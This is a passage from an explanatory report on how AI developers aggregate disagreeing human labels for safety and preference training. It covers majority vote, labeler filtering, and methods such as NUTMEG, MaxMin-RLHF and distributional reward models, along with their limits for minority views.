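The first comparison was between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this unsafe, while older labelers were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Labelers with a high school education or less called this safe, but college-educated labelers called it unsafe, perhaps because it could pass for medical advice.

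They then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that identified replies the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn these objections. The groups' own rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White labelers, Generation Z and people with a college degree. These were the largest groups in their categories, so the majority vote reflected their views more closely.

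Some of these differences may be due to chance, because majority votes vary more in small groups. If 40 percent of all labelers call a reply unsafe, a random group of nine has about a 27 percent chance of an "unsafe" majority, and a random group of 61 has about a 6 percent chance. Comparing each group with random groups of the same size would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The analysis also appears to include the 19 spam labelers, since it uses all 123 people.

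The method can detect lost views only from groups that are stricter than the majority, because its rules can mark a reply as unsafe but never as safe. It would miss a more lenient group, such as one that thought the majority was calling harmless jokes unsafe.

Majority vote also removed some errors. Oesterling and colleagues found labelers who called a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot. Other labelers objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Their objections were reasonable because the instructions didn't clearly cover these cases, but majority vote treats them the same way as the misreadings of the task.

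### Effects on the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether handling raters' disagreements differently changes how a model behaves. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each reply. They then trained seven language models on different versions of the toxicity ratings and measured how much less toxic the models became.

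| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

The last result is probably poor mainly because there was so little data. People disagreed on 85 percent of the 1,761 replies, which would leave only about 260. Using every rating also provides about three times as many labels as majority vote. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority vote because both give one label per reply, and averaging still did much better. If three people rate a reply's toxicity 1, 1 and 5, the majority rating is 1 but the average rounds to 2, so the dissenting rating has some influence.

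These results show that discarding disagreement can make training less effective at reducing toxicity. But another language model scored the toxicity by a single standard, so we can't conclude that keeping disagreement made the model treat minorities' preferences better.

Whose ratings remain also matters. Men in the study rated the replies as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's. The difference was small, at 0.035 on the same scale.

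### How common are these practices?

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reviewed how researchers managed quality when they created text datasets. Among papers that used human labelers, 13 percent removed labelers and 9 percent dropped items with low agreement. Where researchers combined several labels into one, 34 percent reported using majority vote, while 46 percent didn't say how they did it. Only 9 percent of papers reported using control questions with known answers. The real figures may be higher, because the review counted only what the papers mentioned. It covers published datasets up to 2022, and companies may handle their own preference data differently.

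*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a newer review, covers 346 papers from 2020 to 2025. It calls majority vote the standard practice but doesn't count how many projects use it. It also cites a finding that 42 percent of experiments dropped small demographic categories while preparing their data. That would also remove minorities, but it is a different step from discarding labelers who disagree.

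Researchers are under pressure to remove labelers who disagree, because doing so can improve a published agreement score. Munir and colleagues identify this pressure, but they go too far in arguing that high agreement scores require eliminating labelers or labels that diverge. Clearer instructions and better training can also raise agreement.

The labelers face a similar pressure. Munir and colleagues report that workers who fear losing pay suppress their own views and guess what the employer wants. In the earlier example, a minority labeler who learned that their pay depended on agreement might start clicking "safe" on the 30 divided replies. The minority view would then be missing from the data before any filtering took place.

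### When is filtering safe?

Filtering is much safer if the evidence against a labeler doesn't depend on their opinions. In the earlier example, a developer could use the 20 clearly unsafe replies as test questions. The people who always click "safe" would get all 20 wrong, and the random clickers about 10. The careful minority would get none wrong, even though they agree with the majority less often than the people who always click "safe" do.

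| | Filtering is riskier when | Filtering is safer when |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the labeler | They disagree with others | They fail attention checks or questions with undisputed answers |
| Type of item | The answer depends on values or taste | Someone can check the answer |
| Balance of opinion | A small minority disagrees with a large majority | Careful labelers nearly all agree |
| Labels per item | There are few | There are many, and the developer keeps them all |
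| Pattern of dissent | The same people or group dissent repeatedly | Dissent is scattered among labelers |

Test questions work only if every careful labeler would accept the answers. If a developer included one of the 30 replies that divided labelers and marked "safe" as correct, the test would penalize people for their views. Attention checks can also remove genuine labelers who fail them for innocent reasons.

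Ali and colleagues combined the two approaches. They removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers. They then compared ways of handling the disagreement that remained. This order makes sense because the first step removes many careless answers regardless of whether anyone else agreed with them.

Judging labelers by whether they contradict themselves should also protect people with stable minority views, as long as the measure of contradiction is fairer than the one that produced the disputed 18.6 percent figure for changed verdicts in PluriHarms.

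In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) expect the least disagreement about observable facts, such as how many times the name Susan appears in a document. They expect more on tasks with clear guidelines but some ambiguous cases, such as saying what a picture shows, and the most on judgments that draw on people's beliefs and experience, such as whether a sentence is sexist. They argue that developers should resolve disagreement about observable facts and preserve it where judgments are personal.

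They also warn that strict guidelines can hide disagreement without removing any labelers. In one project, researchers defined television violence so precisely that labelers agreed closely. But the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have agreed with.

### The case for filtering

Leaving spam in the data can also make minority preferences harder to learn. Suppose 5 percent of genuine labelers prefer answer B, the rest prefer A, and 19 percent of all labelers choose between them at random. Out of 1,000 labels, about 41 will be sincere choices of B and 95 will be random ones, so about 70 percent of the labels for B will be spam. In *NUTMEG*'s simulations, raising the spam rate from 0 to 25 percent reduced accuracy on the minority's labels by about 4 percent on average.

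Some dissenting labels are also wrong. If a labeler prefers an answer because they believe its false claim about a drug dose, preserving their vote doesn't respect what they want, which is presumably a safe dose. Kraus and Kroll argue that labels on a subjective task are not all equally valid, because labelers still make slips and misread instructions.

A developer may also have good reasons not to act on a sincere preference, even though those reasons don't make the preference an error. A labeler might carefully and consistently prefer answers that insult an ethnic group or help a user stalk someone. The label correctly records what this person likes, but such answers would harm other people. The law may also prohibit an answer that many labelers want, or a company may decide that its product shouldn't take sides in an election.

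### Erasing a view or overruling it

A developer erases a view if they record it as an error, and overrules it if they record it as a sincere preference but decide not to follow it. The resulting model can be exactly the same in both cases.

Suppose 20 percent of careful labelers think a chatbot should never ask follow-up questions about self-harm. One developer gives these labelers low reliability scores, drops them and reports that the remaining labelers nearly all agree. Another reports the objection from 20 percent of careful labelers and explains that the chatbot will still ask because the answers may show that someone needs urgent help.

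The first developer has made a false claim about what people want, and anyone who reuses the data will repeat it. The second has made a decision that others can examine. The objectors could reply that a chatbot handles such conversations badly, and evidence about how users respond could show who is right. A developer building a chatbot for schools, for example, could use the same data and decide differently.

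A developer has to be able to state a view to overrule it openly. People can debate a rule such as "replies that ask follow-up questions about harmful topics are unsafe" because it states a view, unlike a reliability score of 0.4. This is one advantage of Oesterling and colleagues' approach. The developer should still check with the labelers that the rule describes what they meant.

*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) uses the term "perspectival homogenization" for cases where part of an AI system's development suppresses disagreement without justification, and treats this as a mainly procedural problem. On this view, developers may settle a disagreement if they can justify how they do it.

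Companies can also ask people directly about their rules instead of inferring objections from labels. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out its intended rules, and found that the two largely agreed. It changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. To overrule objections openly, a company would also have to publish the ones it rejects, with its reasons.

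A developer could publish its reasons for every decision and still be unfair, for instance by overruling the same group on every question. But the group could at least point to the pattern, which it couldn't do if the records listed its members as unreliable labelers.

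## Can a method remove errors and keep minority views?

In the earlier example of 100 labelers judging chatbot replies, 20 careful labelers called 30 replies unsafe that most others called safe. They look unreliable compared with the other 80, but they agree completely with each other. Some methods use this kind of agreement to keep a group's views while removing errors. These methods work best on scattered errors, and none can distinguish a group's shared preference from a shared mistake.

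### One correct label for each group

*NUTMEG* adapts MACE, the model in which a labeler either gives the one correct label or spams. NUTMEG keeps the spamming but lets each item have a different correct label for each group of labelers. The chance that someone from group g gives label k is

P(label k) = (1 − m) · [1 if k is correct for group g, otherwise 0] + m · h(k),

where m is the labeler's chance of spamming and h(k) their habit when they spam, as in MACE.

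The developer tells the program which group each labeler belongs to. The program looks for the spamming rates and habits that make the recorded labels most probable, and estimates each group's correct labels. Labelers get a high spamming rate if they often disagree with their own group, but not if they only disagree with other groups.

Suppose four labelers from the majority group call a reply safe and one from the minority group calls it unsafe. Each labeler gives their own group's correct label 90 percent of the time. MACE allows only one correct label per reply, so it gives "unsafe" a probability of about 0.1 percent and classifies the minority label as almost certain spam. NUTMEG estimates the minority's view from the minority's label alone, so it gives "unsafe" a 90 percent probability of being correct for that group.

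That figure can be too high, because NUTMEG treats each group's correct label as unrelated to the others', while groups usually agree about most things. If these two groups differ on only 5 percent of replies, the probability that they differ on this one is 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 32 percent, so the fifth label is probably a mistake. This may help explain why NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between groups in simulations where they rarely disagreed.

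### Tests on simulated labelers

The main simulation had 150 labelers, with 80 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other. Five people labeled each of 500 items with one of two possible labels, so a labeler saw about 17 items on average. The researchers varied the amount of spam and how often the groups' correct labels differed.

As the groups disagreed more, majority vote, Dawid and Skene's method and MACE recovered fewer of the minority's labels. *NUTMEG* reports that its method recovered most of them, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. The method's estimates of each labeler's reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. A developer who relied on MACE could therefore conclude that careful labelers were doing poor work.

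Accuracy was still lower for the minority than for the majority, mainly because of missing labels. When five people label each item and a fifth of labelers belong to the minority, about a third of items get no label from the minority. NUTMEG can infer the missing label from other items on which the majority gave the same label. If the minority usually agreed with the majority on those items, NUTMEG will predict that they agree on this one too, and will miss an unusual objection.

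A second simulation varied the size of the minority, with 10 percent spam and groups that differed on 20 percent of items. When 30 percent of labelers belonged to the minority, NUTMEG recovered 92 percent of the minority's correct labels with five labels per item. With a 10 percent minority, it needed more than 15 labels per item to do the same. Using the majority's label for everyone would have been right for the minority about 80 percent of the time, since the groups agreed on that share of items.

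Much of this difference arises because some items have no labels from the minority. A 30 percent minority is absent from about 17 percent of items with five labels, and a 10 percent minority is absent from about 21 percent of items with 15 labels. A developer could assign a few people from each group to every item instead of buying more labels at random.

### Results with real labels

The simulated labelers followed NUTMEG's assumptions, so real data provide a harder test. The researchers used ratings of how polite or offensive texts were, from a dataset that records each labeler's gender, age, race and education. They trained models on labels from NUTMEG, majority vote or MACE, and another model to predict each labeler separately. They then measured how closely the predictions matched each group's ratings, using labelers left out of the training data.

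For politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest. Even majority vote did better than modeling every labeler, which suggests that leaving all the noise in the data does some harm. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The researchers read the texts and found disagreements that need not follow demographic lines, such as whether swearing makes an encouraging comment offensive.

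These results don't show that NUTMEG kept preferences and removed errors. The test ratings had not been cleaned, so a model could score well partly by predicting people's mistakes. The researchers also dropped any group that supplied 5 percent or less of the labels, which excluded the smallest minorities.

### When a group disagrees with itself

NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group would give the same label if they were paying attention. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups they compared. Careless mistakes also lower these scores, but some of the disagreement is probably sincere, and NUTMEG would treat all of it as spam.

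Suppose the 20 percent of labelers who prefer blunt answers are spread evenly across ages and genders. If a developer groups labelers by age or gender, those who prefer blunt answers are a minority in every group, and NUTMEG treats them much as MACE would. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that demographic groups account for only a little of the disagreement in several datasets, which suggests that this could happen often.

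NUTMEG also treats an error shared by a whole group as that group's correct label. If most older labelers don't recognize a new insult, NUTMEG will record that older people consider it harmless.

### Grouping labelers by how they answer

A developer can look for groups of labelers in the labels themselves instead of asking people about their backgrounds. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, calculate how much each pair of labelers agrees beyond chance on the items they both labeled. A standard clustering program then groups people who tend to agree, and each group labels an item by majority vote. In a Nigerian Pidgin dataset, for example, 11 labelers formed groups of three, three and five.

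Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, models trained on these groups' labels predicted significantly better than models trained on majority vote or on individual labelers. But Belay and colleagues scored the predictions against the majority's labels, so their result shows that grouping helps a model predict the majority's labels, not that it preserves minority views.

The method sets the number of groups by the smallest number of labels on any item, which may be three even if the labelers hold two or ten distinct views. It also needs labelers to have judged many of the same items. In NUTMEG's main simulation, two labelers would have shared fewer than one item on average, leaving almost nothing to compare.

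Labelers who click at random don't consistently agree with anyone, so the careful members of their group will usually outvote them. But labelers who misread the instructions in the same way, such as those who judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, could form a group of their own. The method would then preserve their misunderstanding as if it were a point of view.

### Protecting the worst-off group

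A developer who has found the groups may still want one language model that serves everybody. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst.

The method starts with several reward models, one for each group of labelers. It assigns each labeler to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, trains each reward model on its group's labels, and repeats these two steps. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest expected reward, and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

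Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to play labelers with different tastes. When one group was ten times as large as the other, a single reward model predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices correctly but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. In one comparison, a language model trained on such a reward model beat the starting model 55 percent of the time by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. Training for the worst-off group raised these figures to 57.5 and 60 percent. The tests used only 50 prompts, so each figure could easily be off by 7 percentage points.

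This approach can give a few mistaken people a lot of influence. Suppose 95 labelers value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.6. Five others misread the instructions, so their labels make it look as if they value A at 0 and B at 0.5. A has a much higher average, but the method chooses B because B's lowest value for any group is 0.5 and A's is 0. *MPO* (2025) describes the rule as a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the sum as small as possible. All the weight then goes to the worst-off group, whatever its size.

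The method's choice also depends on how the developer compares rewards between groups. Labelers' comparisons reveal only the gap between two answers, so the five labelers would make the same choices if they valued A at 1 and B at 1.5, but the method would then choose A. The developer therefore has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, and the labels don't determine which scale is right.

### A model of each labeler

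A developer could predict each labeler's answers separately instead of using groups. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms that do this on 46 datasets of people's ratings of text. The algorithms were less accurate for people who disagreed more with others. On a five-point scale, the squared error was about 0.4 higher for a labeler whose rate of disagreement was one standard deviation above average. The pattern remained when the researchers left out any one of the six families of algorithm.

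Lowmanstone and colleagues had also expected the algorithms to do better on people who had supplied more labels, but they found no significant effect. Extra labels may still help, because the study compared people who had supplied different amounts of data and did not test what happens when the same person supplies more.

The poor predictions for labelers who often disagree with others are worrying for people with unpopular opinions, but carelessness could explain part of the result. Someone who clicks at random will often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their next click. The researchers relied on each dataset's creators to remove invalid labels. Asking people the same questions twice would show how many of the poorly predicted labelers held stable views.

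Even a perfect model of every labeler would reproduce their mistakes. If someone always picks the longer answer without reading it, an accurate model will predict that they do so again. A developer who treats that prediction as a preference will give that person long answers. With enough labels, a model can average out random mistakes, but not consistent ones like this.

### A spread of rewards

Many datasets don't record who gave each label. For these, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. One version gives every answer an average reward μ and a spread σ, and the chance that A beats B is

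P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 higher, A wins 92 percent of the time when both spreads are 0.5, and 64 percent when both are 2.

The spread is meant to capture "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which labelers judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The text of the answers explained 89 percent of the estimated variation in rewards for the helpfulness data, 77 percent for the harmlessness data and 53 percent for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data showed that some context was missing, even though the method had no information about which standard each labeler used.

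A developer can use the spread to avoid answers that might be very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that a standard reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. That rate fell to 13 percent when another version of their method ranked answers by the bottom 1 percent of their predicted rewards. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

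This kind of caution can protect a minority from answers it hates without giving it the answers it likes. A blunt answer that 20 percent of people love and 80 percent dislike also has very low scores at the bottom of its range, which count against it. The spread of scores also doesn't show whether anyone made a mistake, since hidden context includes both differences in taste and errors of judgment.

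*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the same limitation. Its model predicts the probability of each score on a fixed scale. If some people like an answer and others don't, the prediction can have peaks at both a high and a low score, but these peaks don't show why people disagree.

Some labels may be neither mistakes nor sincere preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward model trained on mixed labels ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. Under this voting rule, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want.

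### What each method does with error

The table has only one column for views that a few labelers share, because these methods treat shared mistakes and shared preferences the same way.

| Method | Random clicks | A view that a few labelers share |
|---|---|---|
| NUTMEG | Removes most of them | Keeps it if those labelers dominate a group the developer has defined |
| Grouping by answers | Usually outvotes them within a group | Keeps it if those labelers form their own group |
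| Training for the worst-off group | Has no separate step for removing them | May follow it however few people hold it |
| A model of each labeler | Averages some of them out | Keeps it, but may predict it poorly |
| A spread of rewards | Includes them in the spread | Includes it in the spread |

### Does keeping disagreement improve the trained model?

In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on every rating reduced toxicity more than training on the majority vote. Finer rating scales also seemed to help. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point by 0.225 and yes-or-no by 0.198. However, the yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data.

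They also trained models on different groups' ratings of how well replies showed awareness of a user's emotions. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings had a similar advantage over those trained on conservatives' ratings.

This doesn't mean that the models trained on Black participants' ratings were worse for Black users, because GPT-4o-mini scored the replies and its standard may have been closer to that of the White participants. Two human experts agreed with 85 percent of its scores in a sample of 50 replies, but they may have shared its standard. To find out whether keeping a group's views helped that group, researchers would need its members to judge the results.

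### What a project could collect

A developer can separate more of these cases by collecting better data. Saravanan and colleagues proved that measuring lasting disagreement requires repeated judgments and that measuring missing preferences requires abstentions. Stated reasons can reveal some of the remaining mistakes.

The table gives rough costs for a job with 5,000 comparisons at $1 each. For comparison, Ali and colleagues paid about $6,000 for 5,475 sets of ratings, or about $1.10 per set. Each set covered five qualities of one reply.

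| What to collect | What it helps to show | What it misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous number for each labeler | Whether the same people keep dissenting | Why they dissent | Almost nothing |
| Labelers' backgrounds | Differences between known groups | Differences within those groups | A few questions per person, and the duty to protect personal data |
| Repeats of 5 percent of items | How much disagreement is noise | Mistakes that people repeat | $250 |
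| Buttons for "no preference" and "can't compare" | Who would otherwise have guessed | Mistakes by people who do choose | $1,250 to replace the missing choices if a fifth of labelers decline |
| Reasons for 1,000 labels | Misreadings and false beliefs | Reasons that people invent or can't put into words | About $1,200 |
| A separate rating for each answer | Whether people accept both answers | Strong preferences between acceptable answers | Up to $5,000, since each pair needs two ratings |

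The cost estimate for collecting reasons assumes a wage of $15 an hour and about five minutes per label, which is roughly how long Weber-Genzel and colleagues' labelers spent on each item. Asking for reasons on all 5,000 labels would cost over $6,000, so it makes sense to ask only about disputed items.

A developer could record each labeler's ID number and offer the extra buttons from the start, then use repeated items to find people who answer at random. Where consistent labelers still disagree, the developer could ask five people for their reasons on each of 200 items. The developer can then group people who give the same reason, even if they have nothing else in common, and examine that reason.

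For example, most labelers might prefer one answer to a question about a medicine, while a few reject it. If those few say the answer is too long, they are expressing a preference. If they say the dose is wrong, a pharmacist can check and may find that the majority made the mistake.
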